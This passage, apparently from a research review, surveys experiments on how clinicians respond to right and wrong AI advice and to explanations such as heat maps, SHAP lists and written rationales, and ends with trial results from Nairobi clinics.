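However, no group worked without AI, so an unknown part of the gap is missing help. The trial also had no untrained doctors, so the course may have reduced the damage without preventing it. (In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, researchers tried adding a nudge for doctors with AI training.)

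### Mammograms, and whether experience protects

Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, calls their study the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion for cancer, and told them that a new AI product had suggested a category for each one. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

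Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, a smaller but still large drop. This comparison is again between right and wrong advice, so some of the drop comes from the absence of correct advice rather than the effect of wrong advice.

A newer simulation found a smaller drop. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents read breast images alongside a chatbot's estimate of the cancer risk. They chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of assessments when the estimate was sound and in 67.3% when the researchers had made it wrong. Residents early in their training lost accuracy, while advanced residents stayed about as accurate as before.

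Clinical training also helped in a study of nearly 800 people, from the general public to primary care physicians, who used an AI tool for skin conditions. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the influence of wrong answers fell sharply with training but did not disappear. But experience gave no clear protection in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (2026). The 225 physicians in that study made harmful choices at 49% of the decisions studied when a chatbot steered them towards harm, compared with 2% when it steered them towards good care.

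### Pathologists who changed a correct answer

Planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that real models make. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a working model whose errors came from covariate shift. They trained it on one collection of breast cancer images and applied it to images from other collections as well, including some of bowel cancer. The model was highly accurate on about half of the study's images and made substantial errors on the rest.

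The 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if too few of the cells in a sample are cancerous. For one common method, the minimum is 25%. Two weeks later, the participants assessed the same images again with the model's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, they did half of the images against a ten-second countdown.

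Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of 25%. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with AI, or 7%, a participant who had been correct alone followed the model to the wrong side. In another 29, the model led a participant from the wrong side to the correct one. The difference could be chance, but the model did not visibly improve accuracy at this threshold. It did reduce the average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. A hospital that looked only at the average error would miss the switches to the wrong side, which could affect whether a patient's genetic test is reliable.

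The 7% is a share of all judgements, including those where the model was right or the participant was already wrong, so the rate was higher among judgements where such a reversal was possible. But people who estimate the same image twice often give different numbers, so some of the 38 reversals would probably have happened without any AI. No group repeated the task unaided, so the number is unknown.

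The countdown did not make reversals more common. There were 19 with it and 19 without. But the wrong answers were further from the truth under time pressure, by 27.8 points on average compared with 19.4. The participants also leaned on the model more, by a measure that compares the first estimate, the advice and the final estimate:

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{|\text{final} - \text{first}|}{|\text{final} - \text{first}| + |\text{final} - \text{advice}|}.$$

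The measure of reliance is 0 for someone who keeps their own estimate and 1 for someone who adopts the model's. A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. Reliance was 0.06 lower for each step up a four-step scale of experience, from under 5 years to over 15.

Moving halfway towards the advice can be sensible. If two estimates are about equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, their average will usually be closer to the truth than either one alone. The pathologist who went from 20% to 30% did this, but if the true figure was 22%, it led to the wrong answer on the question that mattered. The experienced participants who relied less on the model also benefited less when it was right.

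Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, found a similar mixture of help and harm among 185 second-year medical students. The students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. The second ranking was more accurate for 65 students, less accurate for 26 and equally accurate for the other 94. Students whose accuracy rose or fell rated the chatbot as more influential than those whose accuracy stayed the same. They seem to have known that the chatbot had influenced them, but not whether it had improved their rankings. The exercise had no control group, so some students may have changed their rankings just because they considered the case twice.

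### Learning from patients that a label is wrong

The participants in these experiments could reject wrong advice only if they already knew enough to recognize it as wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) instead showed doctors patient outcomes that contradicted the AI, which makes it the closest test of causal reasoning. Its two experiments included a total of 223 self-described doctors from an online survey platform, who averaged more than ten years of experience.

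1. The doctor read about an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome, and a new drug that nobody had yet proved effective. An AI had classified each patient as highly or "lowly" sensitive to the drug.
2. Sixty patients appeared one at a time in random order, 30 with each label. The doctor saw the label but no history, symptoms or test results.
3. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug.
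4. The screen then showed whether the patient had recovered.
5. After the last patient, the doctor rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Vinas and colleagues took the difference, 50, as the correct rating. In the second experiment, 70% recovered whether or not they took the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

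The table gives the average results. The recoveries are the approximate numbers that a doctor who gave the drug at the average rate could expect to see, not the researchers' figures.

| | Working drug, "high" label | Working drug, "low" label | Useless drug, "high" label | Useless drug, "low" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Recoveries with the drug | 19 of 27 | 12 of 17 | 16 of 23 | 8 of 11 |
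| Recoveries without it | 1 of 3 | 3 of 13 | 5 of 7 | 13 of 19 |
| Average rating | 70 | 51 | 68 | 47 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In both experiments, doctors gave the drug much more often to patients with the "high" label and rated it about 20 points more effective for them. When the drug worked, about five more of every 30 patients with the "low" label would have recovered if doctors had treated them as often as those with the "high" label.

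The working drug also made the labels look right. About 20 of the 30 patients with the "high" label recovered, compared with about 15 of the 30 with the "low" label, but only because more of the "high" group had received the drug. The pneumonia data misled Caruana's program in much the same way, since the asthmatic patients did well because of their treatment. To discover that the labels were uninformative, a doctor had to compare the treated patients in the two groups. Their recovery rates were nearly the same, at 19 in 27 and 12 in 17, but with so few patients a real difference of 20 percentage points could easily go undetected. A doctor who assumed that the AI had been trained on thousands of patients had little reason to stop trusting the labels after seeing 60.

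The ratings of the useless drug are harder to defend. They were only two to four points lower than those of the working drug, although the working drug raised the recovery rate by 50 points. A doctor who gave the useless drug at the average rate would have seen about 18 of 26 untreated patients recover, roughly the same proportion as among treated patients. That is enough evidence to rule out a large benefit, but not a small one.

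Many doctors may have made the mistake of judging the drug by how often treated patients got better, without subtracting how often untreated patients did. For patients with the "high" label, their average ratings of 70 and 68 are close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered in both experiments. The averages are not enough to confirm this explanation, but the mistake is well known and is the reason drug trials have a placebo group.

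It is less clear that AI was to blame. No doctor saw patients without labels, and earlier research had found that people often believe useless treatments work when most patients recover anyway. In 2025, the same researchers had run the task with ordinary internet users, without attributing the labels to an AI, and had found the same pattern. In the first experiment with doctors, neither their attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this AI's reliability had a detectable effect on how they used the drug. The results therefore show that a wrong label can influence doctors, much as it can other people, but not that a label from an AI is more persuasive than one from a textbook or a colleague.

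Vinas and colleagues discuss whether the doctors were biased or sensibly deferential. Doctors learn to depart from established classifications only for a strong reason, since any one doctor sees few patients. Participants weren't told whether the AI had been tested, so they may have assumed it had. The researchers reply that the ratings, at least, should have reflected the recoveries, since a doctor can follow a protocol and still notice that the drug isn't working. This reply is convincing about the useless drug but much less so about the labels, because there was so little evidence against them.

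Physiological reasoning could not have helped in either experiment because the disease and the drug had no mechanism. Nobody could work out why some patients should respond better than others, or whether a patient's course after treatment made sense. The experiments tested whether doctors can learn cause and effect by counting outcomes, a skill that even doctors with an excellent grasp of physiology may lack.

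### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Physiology did matter in an experiment by Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They put 38 intensive care doctors, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and chose the next hour's doses of fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that tightens the blood vessels. The doctor then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI, and chose the doses again. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation.

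The researchers wrote all six recommendations. Four were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme doses of one or both treatments. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor dose in a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. Someone who works through the mechanism can see the danger, because tighter vessels make it harder for the heart to push blood forward, and more of it may leak back through the valves. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports that doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe ratings.

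The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations because it also counts doctors who would have let the dose go ahead but had asked for a senior colleague's opinion. That colleague might well have stopped it. However, doctors had asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, so a request did not always mean they had noticed a problem. The share rose to 57% after unsafe advice, which suggests that some doctors had noticed one.

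Doctors who refused the advice were sometimes still affected by it. On average, the doctors changed their vasopressor dose by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice, partly because the unsafe doses were further from what they had first chosen. Festor and colleagues also had the nurse argue for one of the two unsafe recommendations. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted a dose they had intended to stop.

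Nineteen of the doctors wore glasses that tracked their gaze. When the advice was unsafe, they looked more at the AI's screen but no more at the patient, the monitor or the chart. Festor and colleagues take this to mean that the doctors did not go back to the clinical evidence to work out why the advice might be wrong. The doctors may not have needed to, since they had just examined the patient and chosen a dose, and an extreme recommendation would have stood out against it.

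Several features of the experiment made the errors easier to catch than they might be on a real ward. The doctors had formed their own view first, they were under no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the AI on current patients. Asking the doctors whether to stop a recommendation also reminded them that it might need stopping. The 83% is therefore better evidence of what intensive care doctors can do under good conditions than of what they usually do.

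### Improving on poor advice

Bad advice can also influence doctors who don't accept it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult written cases based on real patients. The physicians chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment, which a panel of five specialists had already rated. The advice came from a real model that had done well on past patients overall but worse on complex ones.

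Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose one of the panel's top-rated options 56.3% of the time, compared with the 31.8% they would have reached by always following the recommendation. This comparison slightly overstates how well they handled the advice, because physicians without any advice reached 47.1%, so ignoring the AI would also have beaten 31.8%. The difference between 56.3% and 47.1% could be due to chance, but the poor advice did not make the group's choices worse, as it would have if most of them had followed it.

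This may be because physicians who received a poor recommendation often picked a treatment next to it, for example the same amount of fluid with a different use of vasopressors. These neighbouring choices were far more likely to be top-rated than more distant ones. Some physicians also reported that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. But physicians did defer to the AI as well. The share whose choice exactly matched its recommendation rose from 8.0% without advice to 26.8% with it, and the rise was not reliably smaller when the recommendation was poor.

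Making the advice less direct did not help. Sivaraman and colleagues had expected physicians to reason more independently if the AI listed several options or only warned against the worst ones. Physicians who saw the warnings made top-rated choices 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw a single recommendation.

### Lost reasoning or reasonable trust?

None of these results shows that clinicians had lost the ability to reason. Each of the 38 reversals in the pathology study came from a participant who had given the right answer alone two weeks earlier, but who now set their own skill aside or gave the model's answer more weight. The sessions were also too short for a skill to fade. The physicians in Sivaraman's experiment typically finished in 18 minutes, and the simulated ward round took about an hour.

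Whether it was reasonable to trust the advice depends on how often it was right, which the researchers usually controlled. In the earlier example of a doctor who is right about 80 patients in 100 and a model that is right about 90, the model was right in most of their disagreements, so a doctor with no other information should side with it. If the model were right only 70% of the time, as in the main part of the mammogram experiment, it would be right in 37% of the disagreements. At 50%, the rate in the flawed half of Qazi's trial, it would be right in 20%. Deferring is therefore sensible with some tools and harmful with others. The participants had no way to know which kind they had, and Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

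But reasonable trust also varies from case to case. A doctor should follow a good tool more readily when the findings are ambiguous and resist it when the findings plainly contradict its advice. The intensive care doctors mostly did this when the recommended doses were extreme, but the physicians in Sivaraman's experiment did so only in part, since they adopted poor recommendations outright about as readily as good ones.

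The high rates of planted errors make it hard to say how often wrong advice would mislead clinicians in practice. Participants who see a wrong suggestion in every second or third case have more chances to become suspicious than a nurse whose sepsis model is nearly always right when it gives no alert, so the experiments may understate the problem. They may also overstate it, because a careless answer in an experiment harms no patient, and in practice a patient who fails to improve gives the doctor another chance to notice the mistake.

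Written cases also leave out the work of gathering information, because someone has already chosen the relevant facts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models have used fixed written cases or structured tasks rather than a consultation in progress. During a consultation, an early wrong suggestion could influence what the doctor asks and examines, so the doctor could miss evidence that might have exposed the error.

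The two sepsis experiments were the only ones in which doctors could clearly have used physiology to test the advice, and doctors in both resisted bad advice comparatively well. Physiological reasoning may not be the reason, because the participants were specialists working on familiar problems and, in the simulation, had committed to a dose beforehand. Neither experiment compared doctors who reasoned from mechanisms with doctors who did not.

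## Experiments on whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Developers often try to make wrong outputs easier to spot by adding an explanation, meaning information about why the model gave its answer. An effective explanation should lead clinicians to follow wrong outputs less often without rejecting more of the right ones. If they follow both right and wrong outputs more often, the explanation has only made the model more persuasive.

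### Heat maps, weighted lists and written rationales

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. One common method, Grad-CAM, looks inside the neural network that read the image. Each layer of the network produces many grids of numbers, and each grid responds to some visual pattern, such as an edge or a texture. Grad-CAM takes the grids $A^1, A^2, \dots$ from a late layer and computes

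$$H = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k\Big),$$

where $w_k$ is how much the score for pneumonia, say, would rise on average if the values in grid $k$ rose slightly. The map is bright where $H$ is large. It gives the place where the network found its evidence, but not what it found there. A bright patch over the lower left lung could mean that the network responded to fluid in the air sacs, to the edge of the heart or to a monitoring wire. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review, notes that Grad-CAM may highlight broad regions, and that another kind of heat map can change substantially after a small change to the image.

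For models that use health records, developers more often list the inputs with weights. SHAP values, a popular version, divide up the gap between a patient's predicted risk and the average prediction. Suppose a model uses only heart rate and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when circulation is poor. The average prediction is 10%. For this patient, the prediction would be 20% from lactate alone, 14% from heart rate alone and 40% from both. Lactate adds 10 points if it comes first and 26 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 18. Heart rate adds 4 or 20, which gives it 12. With $n$ inputs, the value of input $i$ is the average over every possible order,

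$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(B \cup \{i\}) - v(B)\big],$$

where $B$ is the set of inputs that come before $i$ and $v$ is the prediction from those inputs alone.

The two values add up to the full 30 points, but the list doesn't show that 16 of those points come from the combination of high lactate and fast heart rate. It also doesn't show why the lactate is high or whether lowering it would help the patient.

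Language models can write a rationale that reads like a colleague's reasoning, but sometimes a different model made the diagnosis. In a dermatology experiment described below, one network diagnosed a skin photograph and a separate language model then wrote a justification for that diagnosis. Even if the same language model does both, its stated reasons may not be what determined its answer.

### Explaining the model or explaining the illness

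Heat maps and weighted lists describe the model's computation, while a written rationale usually describes the patient's illness. An explanation can describe one well and the other badly. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest. A list with "priest's visit" near the top would describe the model accurately without explaining why the patient was dying. It would still help a hospital decide whether to install the model, because the predictions would go wrong if visiting habits changed.

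By contrast, an irregular border is a sound reason to suspect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, even if the network responded to a ruler in the photograph instead. A doctor can test the diagnosis by checking the border on the patient's skin, but this doesn't show whether the model will be right about the next patient.

### Heat maps that lit up the bones

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested heat maps as explanations of a model's ratings with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read cases of acute respiratory failure, with examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They judged two cases without a model and six with a model's ratings,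 three from a reasonably accurate model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

Without any AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. Adding the reported changes to that figure gives the following accuracies.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
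| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The 2.3-point improvement could easily be due to chance, since its margin of error runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heat maps did not mitigate the harm. The results are slightly less definite than that, because they don't rule out an improvement of 7 points, which would have undone more than half of the harm but still left much of it.

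One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The University of Michigan describes a heat map that highlights the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae, because the researchers had trained the network to predict age and then presented its output as a diagnosis. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought such maps made the bias obvious and had expected participants to stop relying on the model.

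Lack of physiological knowledge probably does not explain this failure, since anyone who treats pneumonia knows that it is in the lungs. But participants also had to recognise that the bright areas were bones, infer that the network was using something irrelevant, and discount a rating that might still be correct. Some may have taken the coloured picture as a sign that the software had examined the X-ray. Most of the harm came from participants diagnosing conditions that the patient did not have.

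Heat maps also added little in a study where the model had not been deliberately made faulty. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes the study, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The difference between the last two was not significant.

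### Explained doses in intensive care

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients presented on a computer. For each patient, the doctor saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, a dose from an AI, or the AI's dose with a weighted list of the inputs that had mattered most. The AI was a real system trained on the records of about 17,000 patients.

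The AI's advice shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without the explanation and 85 with it. It shifted the vasopressor dose by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both cases. Doctors took about as long over each patient with the explanation as without it, which suggests that few of them studied it closely. There was no agreed correct dose, so the experiment could measure how far the advice moved doctors but not whether the explanation helped them reject bad advice.

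Several doctors said the listed inputs seemed physiologically implausible. Nagendran and colleagues see a dilemma, because an AI may be valuable for finding patterns that doctors have missed, but doctors may not believe an explanation based on those patterns. Disbelief would be correct if the AI relied on a shortcut, but a mistake if it relied on a useful input, such as the hour of a blood test.

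How useful a doctor found the lists had no relation to how closely that doctor followed the explained advice. The same group found a similar mismatch in the simulated intensive care unit described earlier, where doctors saw four explanations alongside each recommended dose. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, report that doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but that these ratings did not match where they had looked. When advice was unsafe, nearly all of their extra attention went to the recommended dose. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but the study, with 19 doctors, was too small to confirm this difference.

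These results make it hard to interpret studies that ask people only whether an explanation helped. Truss and Schmitt (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, had language models describe explanation graphics in words for 128 people. The descriptions raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. But people who feel they understand a model better may still be unable to tell when it is wrong.

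### Written reasons for a skin diagnosis

The study of skin conditions mentioned in the previous section compared written rationales with other explanations. According to Columbia DBMI, *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. An earlier version, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), gives the details.

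In one experiment, 623 people without medical training each classified 12 photographs as melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Participants saw either the AI's answer with its stated confidence, or the answer with a heat map, similar images or a written rationale. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed after they saw the AI's answer.

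| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every kind of explanation made the losses in the last column larger, whereas one that helped people catch errors would have made them smaller. Only the written rationale was reported as significantly worse than the answer alone. It also produced the largest overall gain, because the AI was usually right. If these effects stayed the same at other error rates, the written rationale would do better than the answer alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A developer who tested only overall accuracy could therefore choose the format that misled people most when the AI was wrong.

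The rationales rarely described skin features that were absent. More often, they cited features that were only partly present or hard to make out, such as a slight asymmetry in a harmless mole. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. When the AI was wrong, the rationales also made people's confidence a less reliable guide to their accuracy. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that the rationales often made people more confident in a wrong answer.

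The other experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin condition without a list of options. Wrong advice changed their accuracy by about two percentage points at most, whatever the explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them. That may be true, but their accuracy could not fall far because they had put the correct diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases without AI. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would have counted as unaffected.

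Even with help, the physicians put the right diagnosis first in only about a third of cases, while the AI was right in roughly four fifths, so they may have been slow to adopt its suggestions in general, even good ones. Written rationales seemed to help them least, with a gain of 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the answer alone, though this difference could be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues also compared the physicians with medical students on the same task and found more "deferential" participants among the students. But they counted anyone who was right only when the AI was right as deferential, which would include students who simply didn't know enough to diagnose the other cases. Better evidence that physicians used the rationales critically is that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely with the rationales than without AI (a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08).

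### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for written explanations. In the experiment, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 difficult cases with scans. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a plain diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group scored 12.2 percentage points higher than radiologists without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

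Spitzer and colleagues attribute this gain to radiologists being better at spotting flawed advice, but their figures give little support for this. When the diagnosis and the reasons for it were both wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the plain version 30.6%. The step-by-step figure comes from only four cases, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Agreement with correct diagnoses that came with faulty reasons did increase, from 81.2% to 94.0%. GPT-4 was also right about one more case when it reasoned step by step. The step-by-step group's advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for such differences, but it was not significant on the cases where every format was equally right or equally wrong.

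Radiologists did much worse with the ranked list, choosing its first diagnosis 80.0% of the time when that diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can make a list seem complete, so doctors stop looking for others. The correct diagnosis did appear lower on the list in three of the seven cases where the first was wrong.

### Ghassemi's objection and Rudin's alternative

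In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam published *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They argued that current explanation methods cannot justify relying on an output for an individual patient. (Ghassemi later co-wrote the dermatology study.) In outline:

1. An explanation added to an opaque model is an approximation of what the model did, so it will be wrong for some patients.
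2. A clinician cannot tell whether it is wrong for this patient without understanding the model itself.
3. Even an accurate explanation needs interpretation. If a heat map highlights part of a lung, the clinician has to guess what the model saw there, and may assume that it saw what a doctor would look for.
4. Explanations can help developers find faults across many patients. For a decision about one patient, thorough testing of the model is a better reason for confidence.

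*Data over dialogue* (2025) also objects that explanations are only approximations and that designers often fail to specify what the explanations are for, a problem made worse because different users need different things.

The lay people in the dermatology study illustrate the third step, because they accepted plausible reasons for wrong answers. Jabbour's results support the argument less directly. Her heat maps showed the fault correctly and clinicians still missed it, so approximation did not cause the failure. A developer who looked through a hundred of those maps and saw bones highlighted in all of them would probably have found the problem, which fits the fourth step.

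The argument's weak point is the alternative it offers, which, like London's case for accuracy over explanation, leaves clinicians unable to tell which patients the model is wrong about.

Rudin shares the distrust of added explanations but recommends replacing the opaque model with a readable one. An explanation that matches the model for 90% of patients misdescribes it for the rest, and one that matched perfectly could replace the model. In a readable model, such as a short points score, the calculation itself is the explanation. Jabbour's participants might have noticed a line that read "aged 80 or over: 4 points for pneumonia" more easily than they noticed highlighted bones.

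None of these experiments tested that, and research outside medicine gives some reason for doubt. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict apartment prices with help from a model. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had overloaded participants. The result may not apply to doctors, who know more about pneumonia than most people know about apartment prices.

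An X-ray or a photograph has no obvious short list of inputs to score, but a model can first detect features that doctors recognise. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a network that looks for named signs of melanoma and diagnoses it if at least two are present. Doctors can follow that last step, but not how the network detects each sign. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy when they saw only an AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw explanations based on such signs. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The averages don't show whether dermatologists caught more of the AI's errors or just accepted more of its correct answers.

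A readable model would not have settled the complaint of the doctors in Nagendran's study either. They would have known exactly which inputs the model used, but they would still have had to decide whether an implausible input was a fault or a discovery.

### Displays that prompt reasoning

Some researchers no longer treat the explanation as a defence of the AI's answer. In 2025, Sivaraman and colleagues argued that an explanation might be useful even if it does not improve reliance on the AI, for example by helping a clinician justify a decision to a colleague. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues studied displays made up of separate pieces of information, or cues, many of which contain no recommendation.

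The software finds the 100 past intensive care patients who most resemble the current one. It can display what is unusual about the current patient, how often doctors chose each treatment for the similar patients, and how those patients fared. The researchers tested eight kinds of cue on 25 doctors in specialist training, who thought aloud while treating four complex patients with sepsis. Each doctor had a different display for each of three patients and no AI for the fourth.

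For one patient, a woman in her 60s, the display listed a history of heart valve disease as an unusual feature. Valve disease can make extra fluid dangerous, but her latest heart ultrasound had shown no valve disease. Four of the five doctors who saw this feature looked for other signs of her heart function and decided she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors who treated her without AI gave more than a litre. Another patient, a man in his 70s, needed increasing amounts of oxygen, possibly because of excess fluid in his body. When the display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid, 12 of 19 doctors considered them, compared with one of six without AI.

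Some cues led doctors to reason from physiology. One display indicated that a patient would do best without fluids or vasopressors. This surprised a doctor, who then thought of propofol, a sedative that can slow the heart and lower blood pressure. If the sedative was causing the low pressure, the infection might be less severe than it looked. The doctor gave some fluid anyway and planned to stop if the patient improved. But other doctors thought of new reasons for a surprising recommendation and then followed it. A doctor who knows enough physiology can often find a plausible mechanism even for bad advice.

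Showing doctors the outcomes of similar patients can also mislead them. For two of the patients, the display favoured giving neither fluids nor vasopressors, and many doctors disagreed. Past patients who received neither may have done well because they were less ill, which would be a distortion like the one in Caruana's pneumonia data. One doctor rejected the suggestion, arguing that the patient's failing liver was damaging her kidneys and that she needed a higher blood pressure.

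Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether the cues improved decisions, and thinking aloud may itself have made doctors reason more carefully. Other displays less direct than a single recommendation have had discouraging results. In the group's experiment with 228 physicians, warnings worked less well than a single recommendation, and Spitzer's radiologists did poorly with a list of alternatives. Neither display pointed out an unusual finding or a contradiction in the patient's data, which is what prompted the doctors to re-examine the woman's heart function. To find out which cues are useful, Sivaraman and colleagues propose removing them one at a time from the same system and measuring how decisions change.

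## Trials of whether AI reduces clinicians' errors overall

A tool that sometimes misleads clinicians can still reduce their errors overall if it is right often enough. Experiments with planted errors cannot show whether it does, because the researchers decide how often the advice is wrong. Measuring the overall effect requires trials that use the AI's real advice, with the kinds of errors it normally makes and at their normal rate.

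### How often a tool can be wrong and still help

Suppose that correct advice raises clinicians' accuracy by $g$ percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by $l$ points, both compared with no advice. If the tool is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, accuracy changes on average by

$$(1-e)\,g - e\,l,$$

which is above zero as long as

$$e < \frac{g}{g+l}.$$

With invented values of 5 for $g$ and 15 for $l$, the limit is 25%. A tool that is wrong about 10% of patients raises accuracy by 3 points. If the hospital's patients or equipment change and the error rate climbs to 35%, the tool lowers accuracy by 2 points. Clinicians may not notice, because about two thirds of the advice is still correct.

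Drift can also lower the limit itself. Wrong advice does little damage on cases that clinicians would have got wrong anyway. If a new scanner makes the tool fail on easy cases, its wrong advice can mislead clinicians on more cases they would have got right, so $l$ rises.

The calculation treats all errors as equal, but some are more harmful than others. For every 1,000 patients, a tool might prevent 40 needless antibiotic prescriptions but cause two missed heart attacks. Total errors would fall by 38, but a hospital could reasonably refuse to use it. A trial would also need far more patients to detect the increase in missed heart attacks than the change in prescribing.

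### Fewer errors in Nairobi clinics

The largest tests in patient care come from Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the patient's record to GPT-4o as the clinician fills it in. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow bell marks advice the clinician can open, and a red alert interrupts until the clinician acknowledges it. The clinician can ignore any of the advice.

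Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded what it would have flagged. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool then rated the notes from a random sample of visits.

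In the main seven weeks, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the tool (one fewer for every 18 visits) and treatment errors were 13% less common (one fewer for every 14 visits). These figures imply that the reviewers found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

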